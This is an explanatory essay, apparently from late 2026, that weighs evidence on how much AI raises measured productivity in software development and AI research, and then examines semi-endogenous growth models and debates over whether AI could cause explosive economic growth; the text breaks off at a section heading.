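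A separate survey by METR (2026) found a similar gap among 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Even these answers may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value, and concluded that the two whose results it could see publicly had both exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

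This error can also affect forecasts for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory estimated that Claude could raise total productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used it for types of task accounting for 11% of wages, and estimated that it cut the time spent on those tasks by 80%. Under a version of Hulten's rule, those figures give the 17%. In its note, METR objects that people choose to use Claude for tasks it does well. Someone whose job includes writing memos might use it only for the easy ones, so the 80% would not apply to all the memos she wrote before she had Claude.

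### How much more software developers produce

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for approval.

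Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. To isolate AI's share of this increase, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46, or 46%. The size of the gain is uncertain. Two methods that compared users only with people who had not yet started using AI put the average gain at about 14% and 18%. Neither result was statistically significant, though these methods may understate a gain that grows over time.

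The developers don't seem to have reached the target by cheating. Splitting the same work into more pieces would have made pull requests smaller, but the median size grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where it might have been due to chance. This fits the first METR trial, in which developers worked on old and complex projects.

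The company's reviewers had trouble keeping up. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, though this measure would miss damage that takes longer to appear. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that among 22,000 developers tracked by the company Faros AI, bugs per developer and failures per pull request grew several times faster than output.

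Demirer and colleagues followed software beyond the writing of code, to its release and use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each with a similar developer from a year earlier. A comparison with colleagues from the same period could have been misleading because many of them use AI privately.

Developers who had adopted every kind of AI tool in the study wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of related changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but produced only 30% more releases. An older tool that just suggests the next piece of code had the same pattern of effects, raising commits by 36% but releases by 10%.

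Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common on four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, especially on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps had hardly any users.

A minor update and a major new product each count as one release, so the 30% would be too low if each release now contains more. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which could be valuable without appearing in an app store. Still, a forecaster who assumed that finished software had increased as much as commits would have overestimated the increase sixfold.

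### Figures from inside AI companies

AI companies often publicise how much of their code AI writes, but a share of 90% does not mean that output has grown tenfold. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried a label crediting AI by April 2026, while output per developer had at most roughly doubled. Counting the research projects that AI leads has the same weakness, because AI could lead a quarter of a company's projects without the company finishing any more of them.

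Staff surveys measure something closer to output but rely on people's own estimates. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and judged that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the wording. In informal polls this autumn, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model put themselves at about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

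Anthropic's own estimate of its research pace was much lower. In a public report in August, it described the speed-up from AI as considerable but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since provided an outside estimate, based on an 11-week review in which METR studied internal data and interviewed staff. METR used an index of test scores to measure how fast Anthropic's models improve, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about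 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

The gap between 12 and 1.9 fits the earlier arithmetic. A twelvefold speed-up on about half of the company's work, with no change in the rest, would make the whole 1.9 times as fast. Someone could therefore sincerely, and even correctly, believe that they are working much faster at a company whose overall progress has only doubled. This doesn't show that the employees were right, since METR called their answers very weak evidence and the pace of research also depends on computing power and data.

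The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The tests mostly have clear right answers, which many real tasks lack. Anthropic, which has a financial interest in how the public sees its progress, also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

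Some forecasts of the speed-up were too low. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Knowing that employees exaggerate is therefore not enough to estimate the speed-up correctly.

| Who measured it | What they measured | With AI, compared with before or without |
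|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, in polls | Their own productivity | About 12 times |
| Technical workers, in METR's survey | Their own speed | 3 times |
| The same workers | The value of their work | 1.4–2 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits | 2.8 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | Releases | 1.3 times |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer | 1.46 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's data | Pace of model improvement | 1.9 times |

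None of these is a measure of economic growth. Models could improve twice as fast while their users took just as long as before to find ways to profit from them.

### Whether output is only late

People who expect a boom can reply that finished output will catch up once firms reorganise. A precedent, which He and colleagues mention, is that companies spent heavily on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only where they also changed how people worked and taught them new skills.

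He and colleagues' own data fit this too. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, and took about nine months to double. A study that lasted a few weeks would have missed most of the gain. But better models came out during the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new models from that of practice. Developers who were becoming more productive for other reasons may also have used AI more.

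The reply would be more convincing if releases began to catch up with commits among the developers who adopted AI agents first. If those developers still had 180% more commits and only 30% more releases after several years, the human stages would look like a lasting limit. Researchers could also compare firms that use the same AI tools but reorganise at different times. If delay is the explanation, each firm's output should rise after it reorganises.

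New apps may also take time to find users. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the apps were poor or people had not discovered them yet, but later usage of the apps launched in 2025 will show which it was. If they are still unused in 2027, slow discovery will be a weak explanation.

Another test is whether software stays reliable as humans check less of it. AI can remove the review bottleneck if it checks code as well as people do. If it doesn't, some of the output counted in 2026 will need repairs, and later measurements should show more bug fixes and fewer new features.

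Forecasters who expect output to catch up after a delay also need to state how long the delay will last, for example by predicting that releases will double by 2028. Without a date, others cannot check the forecast, and it can never be proved wrong.

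## How a short growth model predicts an explosion

A forecaster who ignores her own job can still come to expect explosive growth by using a two-equation model that economists built to explain ordinary growth. Critics think people trust the model too much because it is elegant.

### Ideas that everyone can use at once

In a semi-endogenous growth model, growth comes from new ideas, ideas come from researchers, and new ideas get harder to find. "Endogenous" means explained by the model instead of taken as given. The model is only "semi-endogenous" because it explains where ideas come from but takes population growth as given.

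Production needs capital (such as machines and buildings), labour and ideas (such as designs, methods and computer code). Any number of people can use the same idea at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. For example, each worker needs their own laptop, but a million workers can use the same spreadsheet program that somebody wrote once.

Suppose a company builds an exact copy of its factory, with the same machines and equally good staff. Both factories can use the same design, so doubling capital and labour is enough to double output. If someone also improves the design, both factories benefit and output more than doubles. Doubling every input, including ideas, therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

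In symbols:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the stock of ideas, which corresponds to TFP. α, between 0 and 1, gives the weight of capital. In the second equation, R is research effort, c is a constant, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The parameter β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could raise productivity by the same percentage every year. When β is positive, their percentage gain shrinks each year.

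The second equation comes from *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021). Jones's simplest version of the first equation leaves out capital. He puts β at about 3 for the US economy if λ is 1. With those values, each time productivity doubles, it takes 2³ = 8 times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Computer chips have a much lower β, about 0.2. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year for decades, but sustaining that growth eventually took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

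### Why growth is steady now

For ideas to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. R^λ must then grow as fast as A^β, which gives:

growth rate of ideas = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research effort

Research effort cannot outgrow the population forever, because the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%. On Jones's estimates, a population growing by 1% a year supports long-run growth in income per person of only about 0.3% a year.

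US income per person has grown by about 2% a year, much faster than that. Jones attributes only around a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a larger share of people in research, and better use of the talent and resources the country already had. All of these eventually reach a limit, so without something new the model predicts a slowdown. If the population shrinks, it predicts that living standards will stop rising. Without AI, the model that forecasters use to predict an explosion therefore predicts slower growth than most economists do.

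In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) describes a loop that operated until about 1880, in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Labour was "accumulable", meaning that an economy with more output ended up with more workers. The loop broke with the demographic transition, when people began having fewer children as they became richer. Extra output then raised incomes without increasing the population. Since about 1900, income per person in the richest countries has grown at a roughly constant rate.

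### Workers that output can buy

Now suppose that AI can do any job a person can, and that a firm can get more AI workers by buying more chips. Labour becomes accumulable again, because higher output pays for more AI workers. Some of them do research, their ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for still more AI workers.

An example from Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, shows why this loop speeds up. An economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output a year. In each generation, it adds to every input as many units as it was producing a year when the generation began. The table extends his example by one generation and compares it with an economy that has no new ideas:

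| Generation | Each input, with new ideas | Output, with new ideas | Output, without new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Without new ideas, output grows steadily, doubling every generation. With new ideas, it grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold, because the economy has more workers and machines and each of them also produces more.

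Roodman's example assumes that ideas stay equally easy to find. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much harder they can become to find before growth stops accelerating. If multiplying all machines and AI workers by x multiplies output by x^r, growth accelerates when r + λ/β is greater than 1. An r of 1 means that doubling these inputs doubles output. Estimates for the US economy put λ/β at about 0.32, so r only needs to exceed about 0.68. Growth would therefore still accelerate if doubling every machine and AI worker raised output by just over 60%.

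Electricity and computers also took over much human work, yet US growth stayed near 2% a year. In *The Great Inflection*, Clancy and Besiroglu debate why AI should be different. Matt Clancy, an economist, describes a model in which every invention requires a large number of tasks, none of which can be skipped. Each year, machines take over 1% of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the rest. But each task needs 1% more hours every year, because ideas are getting harder to find. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays steady. Growth explodes in this model only if machines take over tasks much faster than before, or take over all of them.

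Besiroglu replies that AI could do that. Most earlier machines served a narrow purpose, and people had to reorganise work around them, whereas an AI with all of a person's abilities could take over many tasks at once. The whole argument assumes that AI will have all these abilities, and the growth model provides no evidence that it will.

### How quickly growth would speed up

The loop is easier to study if we reduce the model to one relationship, in which the growth rate g depends only on the size of the economy:

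g = a × Y^ε

Here a is a constant, and ε measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the economy's size. (This ε is unrelated to the elasticity ε in the example of the programmer's week.) If ε is positive, a larger economy grows faster. If it is 0, the growth rate is constant, and if it is negative, growth slows because the rising difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the extra research. Erdil and Besiroglu write the same relationship as dY/dt ∝ Y^c, where c = 1 + ε.

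Since g is proportional to Y^ε, a 1% increase in output raises g by about ε%. Output grows at the rate g, so g itself grows at the rate εg, and its yearly change is εg × g = εg². When g changes by a small amount, 1/g changes by minus that amount divided by g². The yearly change in 1/g is therefore −ε, which is the same every year:

1/g(t) = 1/g(0) − εt

At 3% growth, 1/g is 1 ÷ 0.03 = 33.3, and at 30% it is 3.3, so growth rises from 3% to 30% once 1/g has fallen by 30. Because 1/g falls by ε each year, this takes 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 years if ε is 0.5, and 300 years if ε is 0.1.

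| ε | Growth after 30 years | Growth after 60 years | Years to reach 30% | Size of economy by then (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 30% | 60 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 300 | 10 billion |
| 0 | 3% | 3% | Never | – |
| −0.1 | 2.8% | 2.5% | Never | – |

Most of the acceleration comes late. With ε at 0.5, growth takes 33 years to double from 3% to 6%, then 17 years to reach 12% and 8 more to reach 24%. In the first decade, growth rises only from 3% to 3.5%, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary good decade. After 67 years in total, 1/g reaches zero and output becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing any real economy before then.

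The last column shows how much depends on ε. If ε is 0.1, the economy has to become ten billion times larger before growth reaches 30%. A shortage of land, energy or something else would surely limit growth first, so in practice a loop this weak is hardly different from no loop.

This example isolates the feedback and is not a forecast. It assumes the loop starts at full strength today, although nobody can yet buy an AI worker that does everything a person does. It also keeps ε fixed for centuries and starts from 3% growth. If firms could suddenly buy AI workers cheaply, growth might jump well above 3% before the feedback added much.

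### Fitting the model to history

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested the older version of the loop, in which more output leads to more people. He assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. He also assumed that for most of history better technology increased the population and left income per person about the same. These assumptions imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. This is the equation above with ε = 1 and population in place of output.

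Kremer used estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990 and found that population grew about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people. Population size alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% once he allowed for the unequal lengths of the periods.

He also tested the model with a natural experiment. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. The model implies that larger regions, which started with more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so chance alone would produce this match 1 time in 24. The match is suggestive evidence for the model,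 but other differences between the regions could explain it. Davidson mentions, for example, that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar population curve into the future and announced, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman. A fuller version of Kremer's model does predict a slowdown, because people in it eventually become rich enough to want fewer children.

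Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve to world output instead of population. His estimates, in 1990 dollars, run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, then simulated thousands of alternative histories. Actual history stayed mostly near the middle of them. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Davidson reports that the same model gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of growth above 30%.

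Two points on Roodman's curve imply an ε of about 0.56, close to the top row of the table. They also imply that the world economy should have been growing by about 6% a year in 2019, but it had taken 19 years to double, which is growth of 3.7% a year. In Roodman's own checks, growth from 1990 onwards was also slower than in most of the simulations. Growth in the 19th century was faster than in most of them, so the model understates the Industrial Revolution.

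According to the fitted model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. The calculation includes random shocks, but not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He compares this prediction to the failure of classical physics near the speed of light, where a factor that was safe to neglect begins to matter. One such factor is the time inventions take to spread, which alone would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion in his simulation turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could shoot up or plunge. He thinks that if the historical pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI.

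Davidson thinks we should trust forecast dates like 2047 only if AI can replace human workers. Models of this kind assume that more output leads to more people, which has not been true of rich countries since about 1880.

### The case for an explosion, and its odds

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons why AI could cause explosive growth, and the feedback between output and ideas is only one of them.

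The AI workforce could also expand very fast, even without new ideas, because each AI worker would help to pay for the next. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 chip prices, a machine that matched it would cost about $15,000. Growth would then exceed 30% a year if the economy invested about 20% of its output, which Western countries have done before. But some estimates for the brain are ten times higher, and at $150,000 per AI worker the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in just over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, and Erdil and Besiroglu do not strongly endorse it.

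The remaining reason is a one-off jump in output from rapid automation. Suppose AI does 90% of all tasks almost for free and people move to the other 10%. Each of those tasks now has ten times as many people working on it, so output rises tenfold even if tasks are useful only in fixed proportions. If plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. This is the same calculation as for the programmer's week, but with people doing 10% of the work instead of 70%.

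Such a jump counts as explosive growth only if it happens quickly enough. A hundredfold rise over ten years is 58% a year, but over fifty years it is about 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than the others, partly because it assumes almost unlimited AI work. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu's roughly even odds of an explosion by 2100 fit the figures Besiroglu gave in his debate with Clancy, also from 2023. He put the chance that AI would match human abilities this century at about 80%, and the chance of explosive growth if AI came to do most human work at 65%. Multiplying the two gives about 52%.

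Other people who know the model well give lower odds. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He gave at least a 30% chance that AI would be capable enough in time, and a more than one-in-three chance that an explosion would follow if it was. Clancy agreed that Besiroglu had described the growth models fairly, but put the chance of an explosion at only 10% to 20% even if AI could do most or all human tasks. He doubts that models built to explain ordinary growth still hold under such different conditions. These forecasters disagree mainly about whether the equations would still apply, and that can't be settled mathematically.

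### Why people find the model convincing

The model has few assumptions, and each sounds reasonable by itself. A copied factory makes as much as the original, any number of people can use the same idea, and more researchers produce more ideas. The model predicts explosive growth once a forecaster adds just one more assumption, that firms can buy AI that replaces workers.

With these assumptions, a single mechanism can account for thousands of years of economic growth, without separate explanations for the ancient world, the Industrial Revolution and the 20th century. Growth sped up while higher output led to larger populations, and it stopped speeding up once richer families had fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the model explains why the fastest long-run growth has been around 3% a year, since human populations have not grown much faster than that.

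The model is also more credible because economists developed it for other purposes. In 1993, Kremer wanted to explain population history, and Jones uses the model mostly to explain why US growth may slow. Neither seems to have designed it to predict an AI boom. The result doesn't depend on these particular equations either. Davidson found that a wide range of growth models, including those that economists use to explain steady growth since 1900, typically predict an explosion once machines can replace workers well enough.

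A sceptic therefore has to say which assumption fails and how much growth would remain if it did. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many objections do only the first. For example, critics point out that land or energy will run short, but don't estimate whether the shortage would limit growth to 3% a year or to 30%.

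## When a model's simplicity is a reason to believe it

The complaint that people trust this model because it is elegant mixes up three claims. Simple methods often forecast well, which is a reason to trust simplicity. But people also tend to overestimate how probable simple explanations are. And forecasters are using this model to predict an economy unlike any in which economists have tested it, which would be a problem even if the model were complicated.

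### How well simple methods forecast

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, searched for studies that had tried simple and complex methods on the same problem and found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. The simple method was about as accurate or more accurate in 81 of the comparisons. Across the 25 papers that gave figures, errors were 27% larger on average with complex methods.

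By one definition, a forecasting method is simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has. A model of US presidential elections with 27 variables counted as simple because it gave each variable the same weight, and its errors were about half as large as those of a typical statistical model. It isn't clear that the growth model is simple by this definition. It has only two equations, but a finance minister might struggle to explain why they can lead to infinite output.

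The methods that did well mostly stay close to recent data. In one contest, researchers forecast 1,001 series up to 18 months ahead, and two of the simplest methods had errors about a third smaller than those of the complex ones. One predicted no change apart from the seasons, and the other took an average that gave recent figures more weight. Green and Armstrong also favour "damping" an uncertain trend, which means assuming it will gradually fade. Someone who forecasts explosive growth assumes instead that the trend will steepen. Their review is therefore a good reason to expect ordinary growth next year, but it provides little evidence about growth in 2060.

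### One cause or several

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) describes an experiment in which students had to diagnose a sick alien with two symptoms. Either one disease had caused both symptoms, or two diseases had caused one each. Among the students who didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

Preferring the single disease may have been good reasoning. If each disease affected 50 of the planet's 750 aliens independently, 1 alien in 15 would have the single disease, but only 1 in 225 would have both of the others. So Lombrozo ran further experiments in which people learned how common each disease was. People still tended not to prefer the two-disease explanation until it was about four times as probable as the single disease. Those who chose an unlikely single disease also overestimated how common it was. But people did accept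 the more complex explanation when the figures left no doubt that it was more probable.

In the growth model, every acceleration in history has the same cause. A rival explanation is that farming and the Industrial Revolution sped up growth for different reasons. If forecasters think like the students in Lombrozo's experiments, they will overrate the single-cause explanation when the evidence is unclear.

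However, the comparison is loose. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes elegance (explaining a case with few of the causes already known to exist) from parsimony (assuming that few kinds of thing exist at all). Experiments like Lombrozo's mostly test for elegance. An economist's preference for short equations may be different from both.

The historical evidence is unclear. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the kind of data that Kremer had used and found little support for the idea that growth rose steadily with the size of the economy. He argued that most estimates for the distant past are close to guesses, and that the only acceleration we can be confident of is the one around the Industrial Revolution. A single acceleration is compatible with either a feedback loop or a one-off change. This weakens the forecasts that extend a curve drawn through ancient history, but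 it matters less for Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, which relies on modern estimates of how research raises productivity.

### Using the model outside its range

Clancy and Besiroglu spent much of their debate on whether growth models are useful for understanding an economy in which machines do most of the work. Economists try to leave out only details that make little difference, but Clancy worries that details that matter little in ordinary times may matter a great deal when conditions change.

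How easily one task can replace another (the elasticity of substitution) is a good example. Suppose AI improves tasks that account for a third of spending, and nothing else changes:

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in total output if those tasks produce 10% more | Rise if they produce unlimited amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 238% |
| 1 | 3.2% | No limit |

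An economist who had seen only small improvements, as in the middle column, could hardly tell these economies apart. If she assumed an elasticity of 1, as the short growth model does for capital and labour, her forecasts for small improvements would still be nearly accurate. But her forecast for unlimited improvements would depend almost entirely on that assumption.

Besiroglu replied that growth has accelerated before. It sped up after the Industrial Revolution and probably after the invention of farming, and China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea have all had periods of double-digit growth. He thinks these precedents are enough to judge the arguments for an explosion on their merits, without waiting for a watertight model. Clancy accepted the precedents but noted that nobody attributes them to a sudden supply of extra intelligence. The Asian examples are also weak evidence about the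 world as a whole, because a poor country can grow quickly by copying technology from elsewhere.

Clancy's doubts about models are connected to his doubts about AI. He argued that if careful reasoning could reveal how an unfamiliar economy will behave, a machine that reasons better than people would have a powerful tool for changing the world. Otherwise, AI may achieve less than both its admirers and its critics expect. At the end of the debate, Besiroglu suggested that any probability from 25% to 75% was reasonable for explosive growth once AI can do what people do.

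Another common objection is that the explosion depends on a knife-edge assumption. Without new ideas, growth in a fully automated economy fades if doubling the machines and AI workers slightly less than doubles output, and accelerates without limit if it slightly more than doubles output. Critics conclude that modellers get an explosion by choosing a value that makes output more than double.

This objection is too harsh on Erdil and Besiroglu, because new ideas give their model a wide margin. Doubling the inputs needs to raise output by only a little over 60%. A better version of it is that this margin is based on research done by people, and would shrink if the return to research fell sharply once there were billions of AI researchers. If the return were 0.1 instead of 0.32, doubling the inputs would have to raise output by about 87%.

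### What happens if some tasks stay human

Weak links could prevent an explosion even if all of this mathematics is right. Suppose people have to keep doing a quarter of all tasks, and AI does the rest in unlimited amounts. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, one divided by total output equals the average of one divided by each task's output. If every task initially produces 1 unit, that average is 1. After automation, three quarters of the terms fall to zero and the average becomes 0.25, so total output rises only from 1 to 4.

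That assumes the people whose tasks AI took over stop working. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of these has four times as many workers and produces four times as much, so total output rises to 16. In general, if people keep a share h of the tasks and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by at most:

(1 ÷ h)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)) if workers don't move

(1 ÷ h)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)) if they do

| Tasks that stay human | σ = 0.5, workers don't move | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers don't move | σ = 0.3, workers move |
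|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |

These limits leave out any later improvement in how well people do the remaining tasks. A sixteenfold gain equals about 15 years of 20% annual growth, so partial automation could cause a temporary explosion in growth if it happened quickly. Spread over fifty years, the same gain would add less than 6% a year.

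Besiroglu claimed in the debate that automation could raise output tenfold or a hundredfold even if AI could never do 25% of tasks. The tenfold gain fits an elasticity of 0.5, and the hundredfold gain would need one of about 0.7. He also argued that weak links may only postpone an explosion, since automating the last few tasks would suddenly release all the productivity they had held back.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, and so do the diseases researchers study. Doctors and builders need licences or permits, and audiences pay to see human performers. He doesn't think any one of these would stop explosive growth, but thinks that together they might. Besiroglu answered that companies could run many experiments at the same time, and that investors would put money into removing whatever was holding up production. Clancy pointed out that investors already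 had that incentive throughout the 20th century, and growth stayed near 2%.

### A model built around weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much weak links have mattered. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several parts of the US economy and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. On this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They also calculated that machines had been improving at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

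To forecast growth, they use a model in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always require people.

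Even the slower scenario has a surprising end. If machines gradually take over nearly everything, growth heads for 19% a year, though it takes a very long time to get there. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ. When Φ is below 1, long-run growth per person is:

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

Their estimate of Φ for private business is 0.95, which with population growth of 1% gives growth of 0.95% ÷ 0.05 = 19%. If Φ were 0.90, growth would be 9%, and if it were 1 or above, growth would explode. Such a small difference in Φ hardly affects growth over the next fifty years. Growth also looks the same for about 75 years whether people keep 3% of the tasks or none. Weak links can therefore justify a low forecast for 2050 without ruling out an explosion later. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that growth will speed up only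 after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

The historical measurements are fragile. If ChatGPT's estimates overstate the speed of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti put the minimum gap across industries at 5 points in a January 2026 version of the paper, but at 3 points in the March version. They warn in both versions that the numbers are preliminary.

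Coey objects that the model contains little specific to AI. In the model, a new idea raises productivity on all tasks at once, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. And it assumes that researchers will turn effort into discoveries the same way as before, although AI could help them find earlier work and choose better experiments.

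Clancy's point about investors applies to the first of these complaints. Companies have always aimed research at bottlenecks, so the historical pace of automation already reflects this effort. The complaint about self-improvement is harder to answer, because no earlier machine could do AI research. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the structure of Jones's model but not its speed of automation. The essay predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Its author expects Jones's model to give a similar forecast with these assumptions. If so, the disagreement is about robots and has little to do with a preference for simple models.

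In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus tested for signs that a growth explosion was approaching. He reasoned that if machines could easily replace other inputs, cheaper computing should raise the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and productivity growth should speed up. After several tests of this kind, he concluded that an explosion was not near. His data came from before the recent progress in AI. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's share of US private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. But this rise doesn't settle whether an explosion is near, because in one of their scenarios growth accelerates while capital's share barely changes.

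### Whether more detail removes the explosion

If explosive growth appeared only because simple models leave things out, it should disappear from more detailed ones. Epoch AI built GATE partly to look into this. The model calculates how much people would invest in AI, how many tasks the resulting systems could do, and how far the remaining tasks would hold back output. Its default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6.

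Epoch AI's model produced rapid growth more easily than the modellers had expected. Growth could exceed 20% when AI could do only 30% of tasks, and 30% when AI could do about 50 to 70% of them. The modellers then added three obstacles: AI companies captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure how much AI would be able to automate, and workers couldn't move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

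The extra detail weakened the growth explosion but didn't remove it. Jones and Tonetti's model is also detailed, yet its main scenario has slow growth for decades. The two models differ less in complexity than in how quickly AI takes over tasks and how much the remaining tasks matter.

GATE greatly overestimates investment in AI. Its default settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the size of OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. Accounting for obstacles that companies and investors face lowered this only from 24% of world output to about 15%. Epoch AI also calls the model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Because the model overestimates investment, it probably also overestimates how soon growth will speed up, though perhaps not the chance that it eventually will.

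Epoch AI also argues that the more obstacles modellers add to lower the growth rate, the more they may be steering the model towards the answer they wanted. A complex model gives them more ways to do this than a simple one. Green and Armstrong make a similar point about forecasters whose clients want support for a plan.

### Steady growth is a simple model too

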